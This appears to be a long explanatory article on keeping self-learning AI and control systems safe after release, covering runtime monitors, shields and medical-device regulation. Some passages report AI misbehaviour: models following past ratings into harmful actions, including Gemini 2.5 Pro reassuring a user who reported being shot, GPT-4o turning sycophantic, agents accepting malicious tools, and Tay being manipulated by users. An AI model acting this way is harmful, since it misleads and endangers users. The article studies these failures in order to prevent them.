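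Nobody has checked any of the car's new examples, but its epistemic uncertainty has shrunk by the usual formulas because it now has ten times as many examples. A field update avoids this error if analysts establish the right answers independently, but a car that retrains overnight has only its own labels unless another sensor or a later event contradicts them.

Feedback loops can also involve users. A recommendation system learns from clicks, but users can click only on what it shows them. If it ranks an item too low by mistake, few users see the item, so the system collects little data that could correct the ranking.

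### Corrupted data

Someone may also supply false data on purpose. In March 2016, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abusive messages in less than a day. Tay is only a partial example of corrupted training data, because it repeated some of the abusive text on request, which involves no learning. Rueß warns that other self-learning systems could do more lasting harm.

The faster a system learns, the easier it is to mislead. With the braking formula above, which uses a step size of 0.1, ten false reports in a row move a car's estimate 65 percent of the way to the false value. A step size of 0.01 would reduce that to less than 10 percent, but the car would take about ten times as long to respond to real ice.

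Agents that look for new tools on the internet face a similar risk. When Shao and colleagues offered agents attractive tools with hidden malicious code, the agents failed to recognise and reject them nearly 93 percent of the time. Even without an attacker, agents wrote and reused tools with potential security flaws in more than 76 percent of cases. If an agent saves a flawed tool, the flaw affects every later task that uses it.

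### A signal that leaves something out

A system can learn the wrong behavior even from honest feedback if the feedback measures the wrong thing. Suppose a customer-service agent has given refunds to 50 customers, 48 of whom left a good rating, and has explained the rules to 50 others, 30 of whom left a good rating. If it learns from ratings alone, it will start to offer refunds to everyone. More ratings would only reinforce this behavior, because they don't record whether a customer was entitled to the money.

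Shao and colleagues tested seven leading models of 2025 on 40 cases of this kind from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each model received a history of rated actions, followed by a new request. In more than 60 percent of the cases, several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best past ratings even though it harmed the user or the business. In one case, reassurance had earned good ratings in the history. When a user then reported having been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

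Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of the seven models, despite being one of the most capable, and GPT-5 did best. Because Shao and colleagues wrote the histories to encourage this mistake, the results show how models use misleading feedback but not how often they would encounter it. The researchers also observed similar behaviour when they let a model build up its own history in simulated conversations with customers.

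GPT-4o became sycophantic for a related reason, but its developers could compare the new version with the old one before releasing it. An agent that learns from its memory may change after any conversation, before its developers can make such a comparison.

### What a test still proves

A test before release covers the system only as it is on the day of the test, when an agent's memory is usually empty. In the experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an agent with empty memory would have passed on every request that later caused a violation, because the researchers counted a failure only if the agent handled the same request without failing when it had no memory.

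A fleet makes this harder, because its members have different experiences. If 1,000 cars each retrain every night, the fleet goes through 30,000 versions in a month, and the developers have tested only the first. If the cars were identical, one day of driving by the whole fleet would give 1,000 days of evidence about a single system, but once they have diverged, it gives only one day of evidence about each car's system, which will have changed by the next morning. Inspecting a sample of the cars is likely to find only common problems. If one car in 1,000 has learned something dangerous, a check of 50 cars has a 5 percent chance of including it.

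Divergence also makes a fleet harder for people to handle. This happened with the three X-15s even without learning. Engineers moved or added switches over the years until each aircraft had a different instrument panel and slightly different emergency procedures. NASA quotes Orr as saying that this was fine in 99 percent of flights but led to confusion when things went wrong. When software changes itself, an operator may not be able to see how units differ.

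Developers can test the learning process as well as a single version of the system. This is practical for a controller that adjusts only a few gains within limits. VanZwieten and colleagues describe how NASA checked the rocket's stability at the lowest and highest gains, then studied how the gains could vary in between. The range of possible memories is far too large to cover this way. Testing eight memory designs at 20 stages with 40 requests requires 6,400 answers for one stream of messages, and every user produces a different stream.

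Field data are also harder to interpret when both the system and its surroundings are changing. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on 1,867 real messages from an employee of Enron, an energy company, before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated as the emails grew more sensitive, whether or not the assistant had memory. A rising number of failures therefore doesn't prove that a system has learned something bad. Running a frozen copy on the same inputs would help to separate the effects of learning from those of changing inputs.

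### Avoid it or try it?

A system that learns from experience has to decide which experiences to have. Suppose that every morning a delivery robot can take either a wet wooden ramp or a detour that takes four minutes longer. The robot estimates a 70 percent probability that the ramp is safe. If the ramp is unsafe, the robot will slide off at the first attempt, and the damage will be equivalent to a 500-minute delay.

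For a single trip, the expected gain from trying the ramp is

0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 500 ≈ −147 minutes,

so the robot takes the detour. The next morning it does the same calculation with the same numbers, because the detour has taught it nothing about the ramp. It may go on like this for years, even if the ramp was safe all along.

A robot that plans for its next 250 trips reaches a different answer. One attempt would settle the question, and if the ramp is safe, the robot saves 1,000 minutes. The expected gain is now

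0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 500 = 550 minutes,

so it should try. But this calculation counts only minutes. If a child might be standing beside the ramp, a 30 percent chance of sliding off is unacceptable however much time the robot might save.

A cautious learner tends to correct its optimistic errors and keep its pessimistic ones. A robot that wrongly believes a ramp is safe will soon discover the mistake by using it, perhaps hurting someone, but if it wrongly believes the ramp is unsafe, it will stay away and never find out. As a result, it may do less and less of what it could safely do.

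Engineers can make a trial less dangerous, for instance by letting the robot climb the ramp slowly when nobody is near, but it then learns mainly about climbing slowly. Sharing results can reduce the number of trials. If 1,000 robots face the same kind of ramp and each decides for itself, an unsafe design could cause all of them to drive off the edge at about the same time, whereas sharing the result of a single trial could prevent the other falls. But sharing also spreads mistakes through the fleet, including any false data that an attacker supplies.

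### The case against freezing

Freezing a system at release prevents it from learning anything harmful in operation, but it can still become less suited to its conditions, and so less safe, as tyres wear, lenses get scratched and roads change. Field updates can deal with slow changes, but not with damage mid-flight, when the controller has only seconds to adjust.

VanZwieten and colleagues list three rocket losses that a controller like NASA's might have prevented. The first Pegasus XL was lost in 1994 because engineers had modelled its aerodynamics poorly. A Conestoga was lost in 1995 because engineers had misjudged the frequency at which it would bend. Its steering system reacted to the bending, made it worse and used up the hydraulic fluid. The first Delta III also ran out of hydraulic fluid, in 1998, after another modelling error. In all three cases the missing knowledge became available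 during the flight, but the controller couldn't use it to correct the mistake.

Adaptation can make up for large errors of this kind. In the X-15 simulator, NASA changed the modelled aerodynamics until a pilot could no longer fly the aircraft unaided, but the adaptive controller still provided acceptable handling. The same controller contributed to Adams's death, so a mechanism that compensates for such errors can also endanger the aircraft in other situations.

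The Space Launch System borrows an idea from the X-15 but changes how it works. The X-15's controller kept raising its gain towards instability. The rocket's controller has a normal gain of 1 and leaves it only when something seems wrong. Without its limits and in slightly simplified form, the rule is

(1/*c*) × rate of change of *k* = *K*ₑ*y*ₑ − *K*ₛ*y*ₛ − (*k* − 1),

where *k* is the gain. The signal *y*ₑ grows when the rocket responds more sluggishly than expected, which raises the gain. The signal *y*ₛ grows when the steering command contains rapid oscillations, which lowers it. The last term pulls *k* back to 1 when both signals fade, and *c* sets how quickly this happens.

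In detailed simulations, adaptation nearly doubled the rocket's stability margins, which measure how far the control response can depart from its design before the rocket becomes unstable. NASA also tested the software on an F/A-18 jet, which flew 95 trajectories that imitated a rocket launch. In another flight test, engineers deliberately destabilized a vibration in the aircraft's structure, and the adaptive controller suppressed it (VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues, *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*).

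The controller adapted little during the Artemis I launch, and its gain stayed within 10 percent of normal for most of the ascent. The flight is therefore evidence that adaptation did no harm under nearly normal conditions. The evidence that it helps in an emergency still comes from simulations and the F/A-18. The gain moved more than expected in roll. Engineers later traced this to friction in the bearings on which the engines swivel, and when they added the friction to their models, the simulated rocket behaved the same way.

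## How can a learning system be kept within safe limits?

A car that must be able to stop within 40 metres may drive faster when its tyres grip better. Ignoring reaction time, its highest safe speed is

*v* = √(2*μgd*),

where *μ* is the friction between the tyres and the road, *g* is 9.81 m/s² and *d* is the available distance. If engineers know only that friction is at least 0.3, they have to limit the car to 15.3 m/s, or 55 km/h. Once measurements during the drive show that friction is at least 0.6, the limit can rise to 21.7 m/s, or 78 km/h. The road is the same as before, and the extra speed comes entirely from knowing more about it.

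Then the car reaches ice, where friction is only 0.1:

| Assumption behind the limit | Speed limit | Stopping distance at friction 0.6 | At friction 0.3 | At friction 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction of at least 0.3 | 15.3 m/s | 20 m | 40 m | 120 m |
| Friction of at least 0.6 | 21.7 m/s | 40 m | 80 m | 240 m |

Both limits fail on ice, but the car that relied on the newer measurement needs twice as far to stop.

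A fixed limit, like those on the gain of NASA's rocket controller, must be safe in the worst conditions, so it would hold the car to 55 km/h even on a dry road, where it could safely go faster. Several methods adjust the limit as the system learns, but each depends on an assumption about what can change and how fast.

### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture restrains a learned controller without requiring any proof about it. As Rueß and Burton describe it, the capable, learned controller operates the system under normal conditions, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified serves as the fallback. A switch, also verified, transfers control between them.

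The switch has to leave the fallback enough room. It may let the capable controller act for another *T* seconds only if the fallback could still prevent an accident afterwards, whatever the capable controller does in that time. If the car can accelerate at up to *A* and the fallback brakes at *B*, a car at speed *v* needs a remaining distance of at least

*vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*).

A car travelling at 15 m/s on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.6 needs 19 metres to stop if it brakes at once. If the switch checks every half-second and the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks, the formula gives 29.5 metres. A switch that compared the gap only with the current braking distance could therefore act about 10 metres too late.

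Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, apply this condition to a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. They prove that a train obeying the condition never passes that point. They then turn the condition into a shield, which overrides a learned controller whenever its chosen action would break the condition.

In a second version, nobody knows exactly how the train responds to its controls. Its actual acceleration is *θ* times the commanded one plus an error *φ*, and the software estimates both from noisy measurements as the train runs. The shield relies only on the braking it can guarantee, which is

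(lowest plausible *θ*) × *B* − (highest plausible *φ*).

Suppose the full braking command is 1 m/s², *θ* is at least 0.8 and *φ* is at most 0.2. The guaranteed braking is then 0.6 m/s², so a train at 30 m/s needs 750 metres to stop. If measurements narrow the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, the guaranteed braking rises to 0.9 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 500 metres. The proof covers any correct bounds, so the software only has to insert the new numbers. Because the measurements are noisy, the bounds are correct only with a chosen high probability.

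Preparing the proof in advance matters because recalculating a shield during operation can take dangerously long. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) addresses this delay when the safety requirement changes, such as when a robot discovers new obstacles. Its shields are built in advance for a family of possible requirements and adapt quickly to the one that applies.

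Feng and colleagues require that new knowledge can only widen the permitted behaviour, because otherwise a state that the shield had accepted could later count as unsafe. This requirement suits a constant *θ*, but it would be wrong for friction on a road that may turn icy, because the bound of 0.6 would never come down.

Their third version handles the slope of the track, which varies from place to place. It assumes that the slope's effect changes by at most *k* per metre, so a bound from one point loosens by *k* for every metre the train travels. The same idea works for the car. If friction is 0.6 where the car is now, falls by at most 0.01 per metre and never drops below 0.3, the highest safe speed is 18.0 m/s, between the two earlier limits. But this assumption fails at the edge of an ice patch, where friction can drop from 0.6 to 0.1 within a metre.

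### Barrier functions, safe exploration and predictive control

A shield of this kind does nothing until the last moment and then brakes hard. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and permit only actions that satisfy

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*κh*.

This lets *h* shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. For the car, *h* can be the distance to an obstacle minus the braking distance. At 15 m/s, with a friction coefficient of 0.6 and a *κ* of 1 per second, a car with 15 metres to spare may hold its speed but not accelerate. With 7.5 metres to spare, it has to brake at 2.9 m/s² or harder, and with none to spare, at 5.9 m/s², the maximum possible with that friction.

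The rule assumes that engineers know how each action changes *h*, and that some available action always satisfies the condition. If the friction coefficient is really 0.3, the car can't brake at 5.9 m/s². If it is travelling at 15 m/s with only enough room to stop at that rate, it will overshoot by 19 metres. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) notes that such filters can keep a learned controller safe, but that the controller usually loses any guarantee of performing well.

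Safe Bayesian optimisation also chooses what to try next. Developers use it for settings that they can adjust between trials. They start from a setting they know to be safe and model how safety depends on the setting, usually with a Gaussian process. They try a new setting only if

predicted safety − margin for uncertainty ≥ required safety.

Suppose a delivery robot takes a corner at 1 m/s and stays 20 centimetres from the kerb. It must keep at least 5 centimetres away, and its developers assume that each extra 0.1 m/s reduces the clearance by at most 5 centimetres. They can then try speeds up to 1.3 m/s. If the robot has 14 centimetres of clearance at that speed, they can go up to 1.48 m/s next.

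The method relies on an assumed limit on how sharply safety can change. If the wheels lose their grip at 1.25 m/s, safety drops more sharply than assumed, and the robot slides into the kerb on a trial that the rule had approved. The method also can't reach a safe setting that lies beyond unsafe ones, even if that setting would be the best.

Predictive control with a learned model plans several steps ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, measures the result and plans again. The software keeps a set of models that fit the data so far. It accepts a plan only if, under every model in the set, the system stays within its limits throughout and ends in a state where a known controller can keep it safe. For instance, a car could accelerate for a second only if it could still stop in time with the lowest plausible road friction. If the next planning step finds nothing better, the car can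 finish the old plan.

This rule assumes that the real system behaves like one of the models in the set and that random disturbances stay within a known bound. Small errors matter because they can grow along the plan. If the model is off by up to *e* at each step, and each step multiplies earlier errors by up to *L*, the prediction after *n* steps can be off by

*e*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹).

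With an error of 1 millimetre per step and a plan of 31 steps, this comes to 3.1 centimetres if *L* is 1 and 18 centimetres if *L* is 1.1.

### Exploring without leaving the track

A car that only avoids risk may never loosen its limits. Braking gently at 3 m/s² shows only that the friction coefficient is at least about 0.31, so the car has to brake harder somewhere to find out whether it could drive faster. Prajapat and colleagues therefore add a second condition to predictive control. Under at least one plausible model, the plan must pass through a state where the predictions are still uncertain. The system then either reaches that state and collects the missing data, or ends up somewhere else, in which case the deviation shows where the model was wrong.

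The SageDynX algorithm explores only where better knowledge could improve performance. It always keeps a safe way back to its starting region but doesn't have to return there between trials. A proof shows that, with high probability, a system using the algorithm stays safe throughout and learns enough for nearly optimal performance in a finite time.

The researchers tested SageDynX in simulation on a racing car and a drone, with ten runs of each. The car started with 64 data points and had to follow a path between the edges of a track, planning about 1.9 seconds ahead. One comparison controller never learned, and another explored for the first 1,000 steps before it began optimizing its driving. The researchers added up how far each controller strayed from one with perfect knowledge. For both vehicles, SageDynX's total was about a tenth of the others' totals. Each calculation for the car took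 about 32 milliseconds, within the 60-millisecond time step. No run broke a safety limit.

Ten runs without a violation are weak evidence of safety, since at the usual 95 percent confidence level they are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26 percent. The experiments also depart from the proof. The software can't check infinitely many models, so it checked a sample of 15. The theory requires stricter limits to cover the models outside the sample, but Prajapat and colleagues did not tighten the limits and instead adjusted the number of samples until the approximation was good. The runs therefore show that the method can work in real time, but they don't test the guarantee.

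The guarantee also assumes that the dynamics never change. SageDynX keeps all its earlier bounds, so its set of plausible models can only shrink. Once the car reached ice, the true model would lie outside that set, but the software would keep planning as if the set still contained it.

### A real robot learns to insert a USB connector

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) offer no formal guarantee but report results from a real robot arm. The arm had to learn by trial and error to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot, without entering forbidden areas of a motherboard or pressing too hard. Before each movement, a network estimated the risk of a future violation and how much evidence supported that estimate. If the risk was too high or there was too little evidence, a recovery controller took over. Shithil and Liu had trained this controller in advance on 200 demonstrations in which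 a person steered the arm away from unsafe situations.

They gave each method three training sessions of three hours:

| When the recovery controller takes over | Unsafe events per session | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 56 | 71% |
| When an ordinary risk estimate is high | 35 | 68% |
| When SEVI's risk estimate is high | 32 | 66% |
| When SEVI's risk estimate or its uncertainty is high | 15 | 83% |

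Most of the improvement came from treating uncertainty as a reason to intervene. The arm also had the highest success rate, so the extra caution evidently didn't stop it from learning.

Fifteen events in three hours is one every 12 minutes, which may be tolerable for a connector but not for a car. The network was also less reliable when Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables. It caught 57 percent of unsafe attempts, down from 82 percent under familiar conditions, and wrongly flagged 9 percent of safe ones. In a simulated task in which the arm had to place a nut on a peg, there were 310 unsafe events, only 13 percent fewer than the 358 with the ordinary risk estimate. Because the recovery controller is a trained network, nobody has verified it in the way Simplex would require.

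### When a new controller needs new tests

A system that learns to drive faster has in effect changed its controller, and earlier tests of its perception may no longer be enough. Let *S* be the safety envelope and *W* the set of perception outputs that are safe for the controller, meaning that its response leaves the car in *S*. The car stays safe if

perception(*S*) ⊆ *W*.

In words, perception must turn every safe state into an output that the controller can handle. Developers who have established this for the old controller know that perception(*S*) ⊆ *W*_old. For the new controller they need perception(*S*) ⊆ *W*_new, and they get it without rechecking perception if

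*W*_old ⊆ *W*_new.

Every output that was safe for the old controller must therefore be safe for the new one.

Rueß and Burton print this inclusion reversed, as *W*_new ⊆ *W*_old, which contradicts their own constraint on perception. If a controller crashes the car whatever perception reports, no perception output is safe for it, so *W*_new is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so this controller would satisfy the printed condition.

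"The road is clear" is a safe output only if the road really is clear, so in practice *W* has to contain pairs of a real situation and an output, which the notation doesn't show.

Driving faster can easily violate the corrected condition. With friction of 0.6, a car travelling at 15.3 m/s stops in 20 metres, so it can stop in time if its perception system first detects a pedestrian 30 metres away. At 21.7 m/s the car needs 40 metres, so detecting the pedestrian at 30 metres is too late. If developers let a car raise its own speed limit, they have to test perception at the highest speed the car could set.

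The new controller also needs its own tests. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for learned controllers in industrial plants. It uses simulated runs to estimate the probability that a controller will fail under agreed operating conditions, and adds a margin based on the errors of earlier estimates. With a limit of 5 percent, the procedure approves a controller if the estimate plus the margin is within the limit, and rejects it if the estimate alone is above it. Otherwise, the procedure abstains and the plant keeps its conventional controller. With a margin of 2 percentage points, for example, an estimate of 2 percent leads to approval, 4 percent to abstention and 7 percent to rejection.

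In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4 percent of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best of 14 alternatives. The formal guarantee allows up to a 10 percent chance that a controller is both unsafe and approved. It also assumes that the new controller comes from the same training process as the ones used to set the margin, and it doesn't cover a controller that keeps learning after approval.

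### Testing the limits during operation

Any of these models can stop being true, so an operator needs to notice when one does. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a statistical test for this in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function *B* that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and on average never rises from one step to the next. A system that starts where *B* is 0.02 then has at most a 2 percent chance of ever leaving the safe set, because a higher chance would push the average above 0.02. If a network learns *B* from data, *B* may rise on average after all, either from the start or once conditions change.

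The monitor in effect bets against the certificate. It starts with a stake of 1 and after each step multiplies the stake by

1 + *λ* × (change in *B*),

where it has to choose *λ* before it observes the change. If *B* rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and *λ* is 5, the stake grows by 10 percent. As long as the certificate is valid, these bets are fair at best, and a gambler in such a game has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying a stake by 20. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent over the whole run, even though the monitor checks after every step and can stop at any time. Repeating an ordinary test with a 5 percent error rate after each of 400 steps could give a false alarm in almost every run.

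The 5 percent limit on the chance of a false alarm applies to a single run. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 100 runs to at most 5 percent, an operator can raise the threshold from 20 to 2,000, but the monitor will then take longer to detect real problems.

Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting points. With valid certificates and the standard threshold, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.9 percent for any starting point. They also tested two systems with invalid certificates, using a threshold that started high and fell during the run. In one, 43 percent of runs left the safe set, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23 percent. In the other, a disturbance set off alarms in 47 percent of runs, but none of them left the safe set. An alarm is evidence that the certificate is wrong, but the system may still stay within the safe set.

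They then monitored a robot arm controlled by a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. They introduced faults during these tasks, such as rotating the arm's commands by 90 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When an alarm locked its joints, the number fell to 19.

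The threshold used for this result starts low to catch problems early. This raises the limit on the false-alarm rate from 10 to 27 percent, although no fault-free run set off an alarm. With a constant threshold, which keeps the limit at 10 percent, the arm still left the workspace in 40 runs.

### Late alarms and unsafe fallbacks

The monitor's guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers. It missed dangers most often when the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

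A car on ice has even less time. If it needs one second of measurements to detect the ice, it travels 22 metres at 21.7 m/s before it reacts, and then needs another 240 metres to stop. Even an instant alarm would come too late, because no fallback can stop the car within 40 metres at that speed. To stay safe, the car has to slow down before it reaches the ice, for example whenever the temperature is near freezing.

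A fallback may be safe in some situations and dangerous in others. Suppose a car's fallback is an emergency stop and another car is following 18 metres behind. The driver behind needs one second to react, and both cars can brake equally hard, so the gap must be at least the distance travelled in one second. The stop is safe at 15.3 m/s but causes a collision at 21.7 m/s. The knowledge that allowed the car to drive faster has therefore made its fallback unsafe. The proof that a fallback is safe has to cover every state in which the switch might activate it, including states the system reaches only after learning something new.

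Stopping suited the robot arm because it could lock its joints and stay in place, but a drone that cut its motors in mid-air would fall. Stopping also doesn't complete the task. The faulty arm completed its task in 12 of the 180 runs without the protective stop and in 10 with it. After Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to correct the arm's commands, it completed the task in 101 runs and left the workspace only once.

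### Tasks without a measurable envelope

All these methods need a measurable quantity, a model of how actions change it and a reliable fallback. Even in robotics, goals such as "do not harm humans" are often too ambiguous to formalise precisely, according to *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026). In a conversation, no sensor can measure how close a reply is to causing harm. The harm may depend on what the user does days later, and the system can't take its advice back.

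Where a language-model agent acts through other software, developers can still set strict limits on the actions. A refund agent, for instance, might pay only if

refunds already paid today + new refund ≤ daily limit.

If a separate program enforces this rule and the agent can't change that program, nothing the agent learns will let it break the rule. The rule caps the loss but doesn't ensure that the right customers get the money. Access rights work similarly. An agent that can't open a password file can't copy passwords from it, whatever its stored notes contain.

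To limit what a system writes, developers use filters that classify requests and replies. These filters make mistakes, so they can't guarantee that every reply is safe. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95 percent of harmful replies and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million replies, it stops 95 harmful ones, lets five through and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. Developers measure these rates on test data, so they may no longer hold when the users or the agent's memory change.

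Zheng and colleagues list possible fallbacks, including reduced autonomy, restricted areas of operation, and requests for human intervention. For an agent, human approval suits rare actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending money. If the agent asks for approval hundreds of times a day, people may stop reading the requests.

Operators can also save dated copies of an agent's memory, run a fixed set of test requests after each change and restore an earlier copy if the agent fails. This resembles the switch in a Simplex architecture, but the tests cover only failures that somebody thought to include. The agent may also do harm if it uses new memories before the tests have run.

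When a filter's confidence is low, the system usually refuses to answer, which can also be dangerous. A user who reports having been shot needs to be told immediately to call an ambulance, so a fixed reply with the emergency number is safer than a refusal.

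## What do regulators and safety standards allow?

Developers don't always decide alone whether a system may change after release. A regulator that approves a medical device or an aircraft relies on evidence about a particular version, so a later change raises two questions: whether the rules allow it, and who has to check it. The answers differ widely between fields:

| Field | May the system change itself after approval? | Who checks a change? |
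|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | Yes, within a plan the regulator has authorised | The regulator reviews the plan, and the maker tests each change |
| Medical devices, China | No | The regulator for major changes, the maker for minor ones |
| High-risk AI, EU | Yes, if the maker determined the changes in advance | The maker or an outside assessor, depending on the use |
| Aircraft, EU | Rules for machine learning are still in preparation | The aviation authority |
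| Cars, UN rules | Safety standards do not recommend it | The maker, plus the approval authority if the change affects an approved function |
| Cars, US | There is no federal approval to begin with | The maker, though the federal agency can investigate later |

### Approving changes in advance

An American manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new application.

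FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan, which are the same in the August 2025 version. The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, and sets the test results the updated model must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

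FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to make detection faster, provided that accuracy stays above a set level. If the retrained system processes images 20 percent faster with equivalent accuracy, the manufacturer may release it. Using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug would need a new application, because that change is not in the plan and could affect safety.

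The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. This keeps the review manageable, because ten optional changes could produce 1,024 versions of a device.

The impact assessment has to compare each modified version with the device as it was before any of the changes. If each update were instead compared with the previous version and allowed to be two percentage points less accurate, five updates could make the device ten points worse without any of them failing its test. Similarly, companies that seek clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to an existing one have to compare it with the version that the FDA reviewed, not with one that has since changed under a plan.

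A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can have the device seized or go to court to stop its sale.

### Devices that keep learning

Under the 2024 guidance, a plan can also include changes that software makes automatically ("continuous learning"). The FDA asks manufacturers to state whether changes are automatic or manual, whether all devices change in the same way, and how often they change. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, an authorised plan under the August 2025 version is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

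The FDA promises only to consider plans that include automatic changes. It says these plans are more complex, urges manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before applying, and suggests guardrails to limit the changes.

Guardrails work much better for some kinds of learning than for others. Suppose a heart monitor is allowed to move its alarm threshold anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. The manufacturer can test both ends of this range and several points in between before approval, much as NASA did with the gain of its rocket controller. If the monitor could retrain all its weights, there would be no comparable range to test. The plan would have to rely on a test that every new version must pass, and the device would need correctly labelled cases to run that test.

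The frequency of changes matters because no such test is perfect. Suppose one new version in ten is worse than the original, and the test wrongly passes 5 percent of these worse versions. With one update a year, a worse version gets through about once in 200 years. With an update every night, this happens about twice a year.

The guidance also allows devices that adapt to a particular hospital or patient, if the plan explains which local conditions justify the change. Adapting might make a device work better for those patients, but results from one hospital would then be weaker evidence of how the device performs at another.

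### One update in detail

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a plan for later changes. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which adds a network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of this information is missing, the software uses the first version instead.

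Under the plan, the new version had to reach the same accuracy targets as the original. It also had to show statistically that it was not more than ten percentage points worse, both at detecting the disease and at ruling it out. The developers ran the two versions on the same 300 patients:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 34 of 83 | 37 of 83 |
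| Patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared | 188 of 217 | 191 of 217 |

The versions disagreed about ten patients. Judging by the totals, the new version was right for eight of them and the old version for two. With a uniform prior for the share of such changes that are improvements, the probability that improvements are more common than new errors is 97 percent. The new version is probably slightly better, though the evidence comes from only ten people. The plan required good evidence against a large loss, not an improvement, and the update easily met that standard.

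The company had also tested the first version on these 300 patients. The comparison is fair because both networks were tested on the same patients and neither had trained on them. But each reuse makes such a test less reliable. If a company tried a dozen candidates on the same patients and released the one with the best score, part of that score would be due to luck.

A change plan can make it easier to update a device with field data, but this update used only offline knowledge, because the new network learned from the same group of patients as the old one.

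### Few plans, and mostly locked models

Few manufacturers have used the option so far. In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4 percent) had authorised plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that they call this a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices and suspect barriers that nobody has identified yet.

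Timing may be part of the explanation, since the FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024. Plans are also optional, and a company that doesn't intend to change its model has no reason to write one. For only 72 percent of the plans, public information covered all four elements that the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users.

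It is unclear whether any authorised device learns continuously. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (2026), a review of AI in gynaecological cancer treatment, describes most medical AI in use as effectively locked, meaning the model stays the same between updates.

According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026), a medical device in China may not learn while in use and must give the same result whenever it receives the same input. The regulator normally treats a new algorithm as a major change that needs its review. If the manufacturer has only added training data, the change is major when performance differs from the registered version by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise, the manufacturer can handle the change internally.

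Under that rule, whether a change needs review depends partly on how many patients the manufacturer tests, because statistical significance depends on sample size. Suppose accuracy drops from 90 to 85 percent. If the manufacturer tests each version on 200 different patients, the difference is not significant, so the change counts as minor. With 2,000 patients each, the same drop would be significant and need review. A real improvement would also need review if the test was large enough to show it. Limiting how much accuracy may fall, and requiring a minimum number of test cases, would keep manufacturers from escaping review by running small tests.

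### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many kinds of product and explicitly allows for systems that continue to learn. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes many medical devices and uses such as recruitment. The provisions on learning cover only this category, so they usually don't apply to an office assistant that remembers past conversations, however much its memory changes its behaviour.

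If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15 requires its provider to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. For example, a recruitment tool that learns only from the people it recommended gets no data on whether the people it rejected would have been good hires. One remedy would be to have people regularly assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the tool's recommendation.

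Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the rules, after a "substantial modification". Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the American plan, but an outside body doesn't always check it. Providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment.

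*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes has to be. A provider could perhaps write "the model will retrain on new data" and treat every later version as approved, although that description would tell an assessor almost nothing about the system's future behaviour. Medical devices also have to meet a separate EU regulation, which has no equivalent exception. According to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, that regulation doesn't explain how to approve or monitor self-learning algorithms, and this gap may lead manufacturers to freeze their models.

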